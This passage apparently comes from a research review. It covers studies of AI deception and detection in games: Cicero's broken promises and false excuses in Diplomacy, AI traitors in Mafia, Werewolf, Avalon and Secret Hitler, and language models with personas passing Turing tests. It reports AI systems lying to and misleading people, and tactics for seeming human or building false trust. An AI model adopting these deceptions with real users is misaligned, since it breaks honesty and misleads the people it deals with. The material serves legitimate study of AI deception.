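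These rates are shaky. In a check against an expert's judgement on around 4,800 messages, the program flagged 39, only 20 of them correctly, and missed another eight. The comparison between Cicero and people still holds if the program makes the same mistakes with both, but it may make different ones. People often reply to a proposal with a short "Sure", and the program sometimes invents a promise from such replies. It also can't detect betrayals of a general alliance, which people often lie about. In one case it missed, a person playing Italy welcomed an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and was deceiving it.

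Counting by message also favors Cicero, which wrote nearly twice as many messages per seat as people did and so could break just as many promises and still have a lower rate. Over a whole game, Cicero broke about 0.2 flagged commitments to each human opponent, and people broke about 0.25 to each other. That gap is much smaller than the gap in rates per message, and with so few cases it could easily be chance. The safest conclusion is that Cicero broke its commitments no more often than people did, and perhaps less often.

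Even if the program counted broken commitments accurately, its count would not show whether people were wrong to suspect Cicero, because players often break commitments they made sincerely and tell lies that involve no commitment. In a sample from four games, the expert identified 16 messages in which people apparently broke their word, but the senders had marked 13 of them as truthful. The expert also saw no deception in 72 of the 75 messages that senders had marked as lies, since many lies are about relationships or third parties rather than a specific move.

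The same sample gives the best available hint about whether recipients noticed deception in play with Cicero. They suspected 289 of 1,868 messages. The expert judged 12 messages deceptive, and recipients had suspected five of those, compared with about two expected by chance. They may therefore have had a slight ability to notice deception, but 284 of their 289 suspicions were false alarms by the expert's judgement.

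Wongkamjan and colleagues don't test why people suspected Cicero so much. Knowing that a player is a machine may be enough to make people doubt it. Cicero also made mistakes that could look like lies, such as contradicting an earlier message, and it omitted its plans to attack. In the survey, 19 of 42 respondents agreed that human players communicated transparently, but only seven said so of the AIs. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". He says it wins because it has seen a lot of Diplomacy and knows which moves to make. Cicero could therefore seem untrustworthy simply because it is bad at sounding sincere.

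### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a team member, went further and wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, the team wrote as MetaAI_Official that Cicero doesn't always do what it has discussed with a player, since it may change its plans, but that it "does not intentionally lie" to mislead opponents.

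Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disagreed after reviewing the transcripts of Meta's games. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. An AI meets this definition if it shows a pattern of behaviour that we would call deceptive in a person, whether or not it has beliefs or intentions.

Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero suggested to Germany that one of them should invade the North Sea, which England held, and Germany agreed to invade. Cicero then offered to support England there, and England accepted. As quoted in a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Cicero next told Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him." Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it planned the attack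 with Germany before offering England support.

Cicero also agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and when the Russian player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

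Cicero's reply about a girlfriend can't be explained as a change of plan, but it is a weak example of strategic deception. Brown and colleagues reported that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because the human players in its training data chatted about theirs. To reduce this, they blocked around 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet". The reply was probably an imitation of this chat that the filter missed, rather than part of a pattern aimed at winning. It could still have helped Cicero pass as human.

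A more serious defence of Cicero in the North Sea case is that it makes a new plan after every message. It could have planned to invade with Germany, then to support England, and then switched back, so that each message matched its plan at the time. *we need to talk about cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. It argues that an agent whose plans flip every few seconds doesn't have intentions in the ordinary sense, so people should judge it by whether its words and moves mislead other players and leave them worse off.

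A detail in the supplement complicates both accounts. To keep up with five-minute turns, the researchers ran each conversation on a separate, independent machine, which replanned only when its own correspondent wrote or a new turn began. The machine writing to England may therefore have been using a different plan from the one writing to Germany at about the same time. If so, Cicero neither followed a single plan to deceive England nor changed its plan partway through. But the programs could read Cicero's other conversations, and the last message to Germany made use of England's false belief. Park and colleagues base their argument on the messages alone, and the recorded intents for that turn would be better evidence.

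Park and colleagues also say that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" part of its data, and they cite this as evidence of how hard the company tried to make it honest. But the researchers used that part only to train a program that predicted moves from conversations, so that they could label millions of old messages with the moves each one was about. To get the truthful part, they removed the 5% of turns in which a player seemed most likely to have lied. The labels made Cicero's words match its plans more closely, but the language model still learned to write from the rest of the messages, lies included, so it could still learn how deceptive players talk.

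Park and colleagues have the stronger case if the question is what people can detect. England believed something false because of what Cicero wrote, and Cicero's ally exploited it. It made no difference to England whether the program had planned this. But Park and colleagues chose their examples and don't estimate how common such cases were. The other study suggests they weren't very common. After correcting for the detector's errors, its 53 flagged messages suggest that the Ciceros broke around 38 commitments to people in 24 games, or between one and two per game. "Largely honest" is a fair description of that rate if one ignores omissions and vague promises of alliance, which the detector couldn't count.

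It is also unclear how much deception helped Cicero win. Park and colleagues say it helped Cicero win overwhelmingly in the North Sea game, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three of the seven could send messages. They compared ordinary conversation, messages only about moves, and random messages from old games. The most useful kind of communication added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from -0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. However, people may respond to messages more than copies of Cicero do. In Meta's league games, Cicero coordinated its moves with other players better than it would have if it had ignored the conversation.

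Meta has not defended its claim of honesty in detail. When Agence France-Presse asked about the findings in 2024, Meta did not contest them. It replied that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that the company had no plans to use what it learned in its products (Taipei Times, 2024).

### Newer language models

Language models have become far more capable since Cicero, and they can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiation. The models played one another, not people. They broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but a smaller share of their promises to defend or stay neutral. They were also more likely to betray their immediate neighbours.

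Those figures are much higher than Cicero's 0.76%, but they are shares of promises, while Cicero's is a share of messages, most of which contain no promise. In the same project's test of how easily one AI could manipulate another, lies succeeded 11% of the time. The only target was one model, Mistral-Small, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and language models negotiate. It used a language model to label negotiation tactics and examined how they related to success. This can show how an AI's style differs from a person's, which might help people recognise an AI, but the study didn't test whether they do.

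Repeating the 2024 experiment with current models could easily give different results. A model that rarely contradicts itself would give players fewer of the clues that Cicero gave, but players might immediately recognise the style of a model they use every day. If the model also broke its promises to people as often as these models broke promises to one another, its opponents would have many more betrayals to learn from than Cicero's opponents had.

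## Can people tell which player in a group chat is the AI?

Cicero messaged its opponents privately, so each of them had a whole conversation to judge it by. In Mafia, everyone shares one chat, and an AI can play by sending only a few short messages among many. The main experiment on whether people can identify the AI in a shared chat had opposite results for two language models, and the more striking result comes from only 12 games.

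### Thirty-three games of Mafia

Eckhaus and colleagues ran 33 games of Mafia with 93 people, who played 2.25 games each on average. The players knew that each game included one AI, and everyone got a new name for each game. A game took around 15 minutes, and afterwards each person had to say which player they thought was the AI.

Most chatbots reply to every message, which would look odd in a group chat. This agent instead repeatedly prompted its language model to choose between sending a message and waiting. The instructions were to speak up if the agent had written less than its share of the messages, and to let others have a turn if it had written more. When the model chose to speak, it wrote a short, informal message, which the agent delayed by about one second per word to imitate typing.

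In the 21 games where the agent ran on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 59.6% of the people identified it correctly. In the other 12 games, where it ran on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, only 14.86% did. Random guessing would have been right 14.9% of the time across all 33 games, and about 15.6% of the time in the 12 with the larger model because those games had slightly fewer players. People identified the smaller model about four times as often as chance would predict, and the larger model no more often than chance.

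The second result is uncertain. A score of 14.86% would fit 11 correct answers out of 74, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 25%. People may have been no better than chance at spotting the larger model, or more than 50% better. The interval is probably too narrow, because everyone in a game judged the same AI from the same chat, and some people played several times. But the gap between the two models is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

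| | People | Agent with 8 billion parameters | Agent with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per daytime phase | 4.23 | 4.28 | 2.95 |
| Words per message | 3.97 | 10.67 | 6.57 |
| Repeated messages per game | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Different words used per game | 28.7 | 66.7 | 30.4 |
| Players' rating of its similarity to a human (1 to 5) | n/a | 2.63 | 4.34 |

The larger model's writing was closer to people's in most of these respects, but it was also a later version of Llama, so size may not be the only cause. Players also had less text to judge it by, because it wrote fewer messages and its games were shorter, averaging 86 messages compared with 122. The similarity ratings are weaker evidence because players gave them after learning which player was the AI, and someone who has just been fooled is likely to rate the AI as convincing.

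A smaller experiment found no clear effect of model size. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people into three-minute, four-member chats and asked them to name the humans. The AIs ran on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. People's accuracy was 72% overall and highest, at 74%, against the largest model. This doesn't contradict the Mafia result, because none of these models came close to 70 billion parameters. The models also wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, the same obvious flaw as the smaller model in Mafia.

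The 72% is probably the share of individual members whom people labelled correctly, because that fits the other two scores Di Maio and colleagues report, a precision of 50% and a recall of 66% for naming humans. They compare it with a chance level of 12.5%, but that is the probability of guessing exactly which of the three other members are human. When precision is 50%, accuracy always equals what a player would get by calling everyone an AI. People still showed some ability, since the scores imply that they labelled 66% of the humans and about 25% of the AIs as human.

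In the Mafia games, the players who wrote the most in a daytime phase were the most likely to be voted out. Eckhaus and colleagues take this as support for an agent that keeps to its share of the conversation. The larger model was quieter than the people it played with, which may have helped it. But the causation could run the other way, because accused players have to write more to defend themselves. The votes also show whom people suspected of being mafia, not whom they took for the AI.

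### A trace that programs find and people miss

Eckhaus and colleagues found that a simple program could tell the AI's messages from people's. They turned each message into a list of numbers representing its content, then fitted a classifier that finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best separates the two groups. Its F1 score was 0.98 for the smaller model and 0.99 for the larger one, even though people couldn't pick out the larger model.

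These scores are probably too good. The classifier had 1,024 numbers for each message, and the 12 games with the larger model had only about 1,035 messages. With that many numbers per message, a classifier can separate almost any two groups in the data it learned from, and Eckhaus and colleagues don't mention testing theirs on new messages. The same method separated mafia messages from bystanders' messages with an F1 of 0.96 in those 12 games, whereas the best programs of Ibraheem and colleagues reached only 0.50 when they looked for mafia members in new games. The AI also wrote only 275 of the 3,593 messages, so if the F1 score for telling AI and human messages apart is for recognising the human ones, a program that called every message human would get 0.96.

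Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the program judged groups it hadn't learned from. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. The groups ranked survival gear, discussed a self-driving car dilemma or made up a film plot. Some groups included one or two AIs told to write casually and make occasional small errors. Participants learned about the AIs only afterwards, when they had to label each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

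People called 31.7% of the AIs "AI", but they also called 27.6% of the humans "AI", a difference that could be due to chance. In groups of two humans and one AI, a program that used features of the writing picked out the AI 95.3% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. It did just as well without timing information.

Participants noticed whether an AI was supportive or argumentative and trusted it accordingly, but they misread the signs that a teammate was an AI. For example, they were less likely to suspect teammates with a more conversational style, even though the AIs were the more conversational ones.

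The AIs' messages differed statistically from people's, but a Mafia player may not be able to notice the differences in a 15-minute game. The programs learned from many messages that researchers had labelled as human or AI. A player had no such examples and saw, on average, only eight messages from the AI among the 109 in a game, while also trying to work out who was in the mafia. Some of the best clues are also hard to notice while reading. For example, the AIs in the group tasks used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of".

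### Debating with agents nobody mentioned

People sometimes notice an AI without being told to look for one. Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, recruited students for a one-hour game about which diet best balances nutrition and the climate. Players talked in private pairs. They earned a point for changing somebody's mind and three for ending the game with the most popular opinion, and the top two scorers got double pay. In 17 of the games, three of the six players were agents running on GPT-4 and Llama 2. The researchers told players about the agents only at the end, and gave players colours instead of names to avoid implying that everyone was human.

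Fourteen people identified an agent during these games, which Flamino and colleagues report as 27.4% of the people in the mixed games (14 of 51 seats). Some people who joined the study never took part in a conversation. If all of them were in the mixed games, the share among active players would be 38%.

Both figures come from searching the players' messages for the words "bot", "AI", "ChatGPT" and "chatbot". Nobody asked the players to guess, so neither figure is a detection rate like the one in the Mafia experiment. The search missed anyone who suspected an AI but didn't say so. It also had no chance level, although a random accusation would be right 60% of the time, because three of each person's five opponents were agents. One person accused a human in a game that had no agents.

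The agents often gave themselves away through software faults rather than through their opinions. One ended a conversation abruptly because it had reached its message limit, another argued with itself, and another greeted the same person several times. Others were too long-winded or formal, or repeated their phrasing. In 13 of the 21 conversations in which a person accused an agent, the accusation followed a mistake or giveaway of this kind. In the other eight, the person was already looking for an AI. Some of the people who played Avalon in the study by Rahimirad and colleagues also noticed non-human players without being told about them.

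People who identified an agent did not always tell the others. In the nine games where somebody identified one, 13 other people never did. Flamino and colleagues found six conversations in which one person discussed the discovery with another. Players had little reason to share it, because they earned nothing for exposing an agent, and an agent that shared their opinion still counted towards their majority. They also had no group chat. In Mafia, an accusation reaches everyone, but a player gains from making it only if the others think that being an AI is a reason to vote against someone.

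### When the questioner can ask anything

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the judge's only task is to tell a machine from a person. The judge usually exchanges text messages with one of each at the same time, while both try to seem human, and then says which is the person. The judge has better conditions than a Mafia player, who also has to find a traitor and share the conversation with other players. The judge can also compare the AI directly with a human and knows there is exactly one of each, so a random guess is right half the time.

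Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, tested an easier version of this task, in which people talked to one partner at a time for five minutes and judged whether that partner was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real humans 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. The title slightly overstates the result, since people still judged real humans to be human more often than they did GPT-4.

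Judges did worse in the full three-party version. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), 284 people played 1,023 five-minute games, and another 205 later played 396 games of 15 minutes. Some models had instructions to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others had only background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human.

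| AI | Judges chose it as the human, 5 minutes | Judges chose it as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | n/a |
| GPT-5 with a persona | n/a | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) without a persona | 38% | n/a |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | n/a |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | n/a |

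Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four, which is much worse than guessing. They usually recognised ELIZA, so carelessness alone doesn't explain this. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and AIs behave, so they may choose a model that matches their idea of a human better than the real person does. Judges who used chatbots often, or said they knew a lot about language models, were not consistently better at telling the two apart.

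These results also limit what the Mafia experiment can show about model size. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was far larger than either Mafia model, yet judges still usually identified it as the AI when it had no persona. The Mafia agent also had instructions to write short, slangy messages, and the 70-billion-parameter model may have followed them better. If so, the quality of the imitation depends on both the model and its instructions.

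Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) got a different result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for the human. They argue that claims of success were premature. However, they tested GPT-4, which is older than the models that did best in Jones and Bergen's tests, so the extra time may not explain the difference.

A more recent test without a time limit supports this view. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected it to do worse than in English because it would have seen less Finnish in training. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to spot the AI, but the judges did much worse than the participants in the GPT-4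 test.

Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the same description of the experiment that the people received and asked it to write its own instructions, instead of writing a persona for it. Jones and Bergen had found that their models did much worse without a detailed persona from the researchers, which suggested that those models couldn't work out how to seem human on their own. The newer model apparently could, at least in Finnish.

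The Finnish judges relied heavily on style, but when they based a verdict on wording or grammar, they were wrong more often than right, mostly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. They did somewhat better when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings, or asked questions meant to expose a language model's limitations. In the English tests, the judges who said something bizarre or told their partners to ignore previous instructions were the most accurate, but few tried this.

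Programs also do better than human judges at the Turing test. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had programs pick which conversation in each of 557 pairs from the five-minute games was between two people. The games' live judges were right 54.6% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable text is to a language model, was right 89.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 language model from Anthropic, was right 77.9% of the time from reading the conversations.

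Personas explain much of the gap. People were right 68.5% of the time against AIs without a persona and 39.9% against AIs with one. With personas, Claude's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59.0%, but GPTZero's hardly changed. Hager and colleagues suggest that people and language models judge what a partner says and how it behaves, which a persona can disguise. GPTZero instead picks up statistical patterns that remain. However, it did little better than guessing on ELIZA, which any reader can tell is a machine.

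### Passing as human and being believed

In a Turing test, the AI's deception is passing as human, so a judge who picks it as the human has believed a lie. Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models" in a UC San Diego news release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. In Mafia, identifying the AI is much less closely tied to detecting deception, because the AI may be an honest bystander, and players who spot it may still believe what it says.

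The Mafia results suggest that being recognised did the AI little harm. Eckhaus and colleagues report that the agent won about as often as human players, both as a bystander and as a mafia member, with either model, including the 8-billion-parameter one that most players could identify as the AI. This isn't strong evidence, because teams win together and players were asked to identify the AI only after the game, when they had seen all of its messages. But the result makes sense, since knowing which player was the AI didn't reveal whether it was in the mafia.

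An AI can also go undetected without being persuasive. In Flamino and colleagues' mixed diet games, people seldom exposed the agents, but they changed their opinion after 4 of 134 completed conversations with an agent (3%), compared with 7 of 45 with another person (16%). Most of the conversations with agents contained no accusation, so voiced suspicion can't explain much of this difference. People also rated the agents as less confident than humans.

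Other AIs have affected people who didn't recognise them. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same group tasks in which people couldn't tell AIs from humans. Groups with an argumentative AI felt less safe speaking up and had worse discussions, according to raters who didn't know which groups included AIs. Groups with a supportive AI had better discussions. These effects remained when the researchers accounted for how well each participant had detected the AIs. The AIs weren't lying about the tasks, so the study isn't evidence that people believe false claims from AIs they don't recognise.

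There is less evidence about how people respond to AIs they have recognised. In the Diplomacy games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people took up Cicero's suggestions only about half as often as one another's, though they may have been wary because it was a strong player. Comparing each player's guesses about who was an AI with their judgments of individual messages could show whether people who recognised Cicero became better at judging its messages or just trusted all of them less.

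## Is an AI traitor harder to catch than a human one?

When an AI has played a traitor among people, it has won about as often as a human traitor. Eckhaus and colleagues found this in Mafia, and experiments in Werewolf and Avalon gave similar results. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in Mafia, based on a model that read transcripts. Nobody in their data played against an AI. *Beyond Survival* (2025) notes that most research on such games has agents play one another, so few experiments address the question directly.

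### Werewolf with AI players

*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent experiment with people, tested a Werewolf agent that processes video of its human opponent and answers through an animated face with a synthetic voice. The researchers trained the agent to guess other players' roles and cite evidence for each guess, with a penalty for evidence that made no difference to the conclusion. Sixteen volunteers, ten of whom had played Werewolf before, each played five games. Every game had one person and four AIs, drawn at random from CaM-Wolf and four other agents with the same kind of animated face.

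| Player | Votes from the human player, per game | Votes from all players, per game | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.88 | 3.45 | 20.0% |
| ReCon | 0.65 | 3.09 | 22.7% |
| LSA | 0.39 | 2.23 | 38.8% |
| LSPO | 0.08 | 0.46 | 42.9% |
| CaM-Wolf | 0.05 | 0.21 | 46.8% |
| The human player | n/a | 0.31 | 45.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their agent convinced people it was trustworthy. People rarely voted against it, but the averages combine its games as a werewolf with its games on the villagers' side, so they don't show how often people caught it.

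People voted against ReAct, which simply asks a language model to reason and then act, in nearly all of its games. A five-player game has one or two werewolves, so if the roles were random, ReAct was a werewolf in at most 40% of its games, and more than half of those votes must have hit an innocent player. This suggests that people were often reacting to something other than guilt. An agent can attract suspicion by being clumsy or avoid it by being polished, whatever its role. The experiment also can't compare AI werewolves with human ones, because each participant was the only person in the game.

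An older and larger experiment makes that comparison. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, recruited 160 people for seven-player text games with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three villagers. Their agent first has a language model sort the other players' statements into likely truths and likely lies, and guess everyone's role. The model then proposes three different things to say or do, and a smaller program picks one. The researchers trained that program by reinforcement learning, in which it played many games and became more likely to make choices that led to wins. They added it because language models tend to repeat the same move. For instance, a language model on its own, playing a werewolf, tended to kill Player 0 on the first night.

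Xu and colleagues split 140 of the participants into 20 teams of seven. Each team played ten games with the trained agent in one seat, ten with a plain language model in that seat, and ten with no AI. The player in that seat was a werewolf in half the games, so each win rate comes from 100 games. The other 20 participants each played ten games with six copies of the trained agent.

| Player | Wins as a werewolf, among six people | Wins on the villagers' side, among six people | Wins as a werewolf, among six copies of the trained agent |
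|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 54% | 29% | 61% |
| Trained agent | 67% | 36% | 70% |
| Human | 66% | 38% | 67% |

When playing with people, the trained agent and the human players did about equally well as werewolves. With 100 games each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of the humans to 14 in favour of the agent, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. The plain language model did worse, though that gap could just about be due to chance.

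The human players were clearly better than chance at detecting werewolves. The werewolves won about two-thirds of games, but they would have won 92% if the group had removed a random survivor every day and the Doctor had never saved anyone.

But werewolves win as a team, so these win rates don't show whether people voted out the AI or its human partner. The agent could even gain from losing that partner. In one example, it voted against its fellow werewolf, whom the other players already suspected, to protect its own disguise.

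The players also knew which player was the AI, and the consent form warned them that it might make dishonest statements. The results therefore show how an AI traitor does against people who are on their guard, but not against people who think it is human.

Xu and colleagues also describe how their agent could give itself away. Because the language model reasoned as a werewolf before writing as an innocent player, it sometimes revealed its role by accident. It might also claim to be the Doctor one day and say the next that it had no information about the night. Both mistakes were less common when the agent chose from several candidate messages.

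### A silent traitor in Avalon

An AI traitor doesn't need to talk to do well in Avalon. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that neither read nor wrote chat messages. It could mislead people only through the teams it proposed, its public votes, and its secret choice to let a mission succeed or fail.

A five-player game with Merlin and an Assassin has 60 possible role assignments. DeepRole keeps a probability for each, updates them after every move, and rules out any that contradict the results. It learned by playing against itself and shifting towards moves that would have worked better.

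People played with DeepRole on the website ProAvalon.com, where they knew which players were bots and could chat freely. As the only bot among four people, DeepRole won 67.4% of its 43 games as a spy (traitor). In all-human games, people won 59.7% of 670 as spies. The difference is about one standard error, so DeepRole may have been no better than the people.

A spy can also win without hiding anything. Even after the loyal players complete three missions, the spies win if the Assassin correctly identifies Merlin. Serrino and colleagues describe a game in which a person playing Merlin kept proposing teams without any spies, and DeepRole, the AI playing the Assassin, won by correctly identifying that person as Merlin.

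DeepRole's success may not carry over to Mafia, which has no missions, and it doesn't show how convincingly an AI can lie in words. In more recent Avalon games with language models, Rahimirad and colleagues found human traitors harder to detect than AI ones.

### Kao and colleagues' comparison

Kao and colleagues compared AI and human traitors in separate games. Copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played 35 ten-player games of Mafia against one another. The human games came from Ibraheem and colleagues' collection, excluding 16 in which players had failed to vote or had technical problems.

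Each AI player used separate prompts to decide whether to speak, to write a message, and to vote. At first, the voting prompt was almost the same for day and night. Because of this, one mafia member mistook the night-time choice of a victim for another daytime vote and reasoned about whom the group suspected. The researchers then worded the day and night prompts differently.

Their machine judge was GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model. It read the public part of each game up to the end of the first day, then the second, and so on, without the roles of the players whom the group had voted out. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

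| Transcript up to | At least one mafia member named, AI games | At least one named, human games | Both named, AI games | Both named, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 0 of 35 (0%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 4 of 32 (13%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
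| All attempts | 58 of 111 (52.3%) | 51 of 87 (58.6%) | 9 of 111 (8.1%) | 11 of 87 (12.6%) |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models blended in better, and so deceived more effectively, regardless of the day. But the pattern reverses on day four, which only 17 games reached.

The overall gap of 6.4 percentage points could be due to chance. Treating all 198 attempts as independent gives a 95% interval from about −8 to +20 points, but they aren't independent, because the judge read most games at least three times. Counting each game once, at the end of the second day, gives a gap of 5.7 points and an interval from about −19 to +30.

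Game size also accounts for 2.5 points of the 6.4-point gap. The human games averaged 9.46 players, while the AI games always had ten, and guessing is easier with fewer players.

The human games probably began with a night, whereas the AI games began with a day. If so, the judge of a human game could rule out the first night's victim as a suspect, because the mafia never kill their own members. That would raise the chance level on day one from about 40% to 44%, leaving the judge's 46% only about two points above chance.

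The judge's improvement over time may have a similar cause. Its explanations mention who died at night, and each death leaves one fewer suspect. In the AI games, someone guessing at random among the players the mafia hadn't killed would name at least one mafia member 38% of the time on day one and 52% on day four.

Message length is another problem. The AI players wrote about 269 messages per game, averaging 110 words each, while people wrote about 73, averaging six words. An AI game was therefore around 29,500 words long and a human game around 430. Kao and colleagues argue that the longer transcripts didn't overwhelm the judge, since it did better as the transcripts grew. But transcripts from later in a game also contain more votes and deaths, so the judge could improve during a game and still find long conversations harder than short ones. Having the agents write short messages, as Eckhaus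 and colleagues did, would test whether length matters.

The most serious objection is that the AI mafia played among copies of themselves. All ten players had the same wordy style, which alone could have let a traitor blend in. The same agent might stand out immediately among people who write six words at a time.

The judge's accuracy also depended on the bystanders. In one game, it suspected a bystander called Ronny partly because several players kept voting against him. If GPT-4o bystanders are worse than people at accusing the right player, the judge will do worse on the AI games even if the AI mafia are no better at lying than human mafia.

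Some of the judge's mistakes look more like poor reasoning than the result of skilful deception. For example, the judge accused a bystander, Elliot, partly because he had voted against River, who was in the mafia. The researchers point out that mafia members don't usually vote against each other.

### Models that gave themselves away

Language models have also been poor at hiding their roles. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) tested them in Secret Hitler, where a secret fascist team tries to take over a parliament. A five-player game has three Liberals, one Fascist and one Hitler, and the last two know each other.

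In each round, the players elect a President and a Chancellor. The President draws three policy cards, secretly discards one and passes the other two to the Chancellor, who enacts one of them. A player who enacts a fascist policy can always blame the draw. The fascists win if six fascist policies are enacted, or if Hitler is elected Chancellor after three. The liberals win if five liberal policies are enacted or if Hitler is killed.

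Bauer had five openly available models each play at least 100 games against four simple programs that keep a trust score for each player and send messages written by a language model. For comparison, Bauer used about 1,000 games between experienced human players on secrethitler.io, most with seven players.

| Player | Wins as the Fascist | Wins as Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.1% | 79.5% |
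| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.0% | 85.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.4% | 86.2% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 59.3% | 97.0% |
| People, against other people | 57.7% | 54.5% |

The models were much better as Hitler than as the Fascist, although both roles are on the same team. Bauer thinks this is because Hitler mainly has to seem like an agreeable Liberal until the others elect him, which is close to how language models already behave. The Fascist has to damage the Liberals' cause over many rounds and explain away the damage. The human figures are only a rough comparison, since the people faced stronger opponents in larger games.

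Qwen 3 32B and R1 Distill 70B also revealed their plans, because pieces of the private reasoning they write before answering occasionally appeared in the public chat. To measure how well each model hid its role, Bauer had a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, guess the role after every round. The judge identified the roles of models that reason at length more easily than those of Llama 3.3 70B and the smallest model.

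This ranking is doubtful because the judge was also one of the models under test. An answer of "unknown" also counted as a successful deception, which favours models that say little. Bauer suggests that weaker models may succeed this way.

The leaks are strong clues, but they come from a software fault that developers can fix, and newer models may not share it. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents played Avalon against one another, and their deception was more patient when they reasoned more. The traitors let early missions succeed, apparently to build trust, in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort. With low effort, they did so in none of the six games that were otherwise set up the same way, and in 27 of 76 games from other parts of the study. These figures don't measure how often the tactic fooled anyone.

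### Can a model stand in for human judges?

A machine judge is cheap and can process thousands of games, but researchers who use one in place of people have to assume that whatever fools the model would also fool a person. None of these researchers tested that assumption by giving people the same transcripts, and there is some evidence against it.

Bauer compared ten models with human annotators at labelling persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or friendship, in 3,727 messages from 20 games. The best model had an average F1 score of only 0.12. Bauer attributes much of this to the task, since the techniques overlap and the human labels were inconsistent too. The low score is still a reason to distrust findings that depend on such labels, including the finding that experienced people use much the same techniques on either side, while Llama 3.3 70B relies more on alliances and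 compliments as a Fascist and more on evidence as a Liberal.

Programs and people can also have similar scores while catching mostly different lies, as they did in the Diplomacy games of Peskov and colleagues.

The choice of model also matters. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to an argument between three players. The mafioso kills a villager on the only night, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The mafioso, the detective and the surviving villager then write two rounds of messages and vote. The villager usually has to choose between two players who accuse each other, so a random guess would be right half the time.

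Ten models played 14,000 of these games. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. In one game, the detective told Claude Sonnet 4 who the mafioso was. The model said it was leaning towards believing her, then voted against her, and the mafia won. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how easy AI traitors are to catch, depending on which model played the villager.

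Costa and Vicente describe the outcome with a formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

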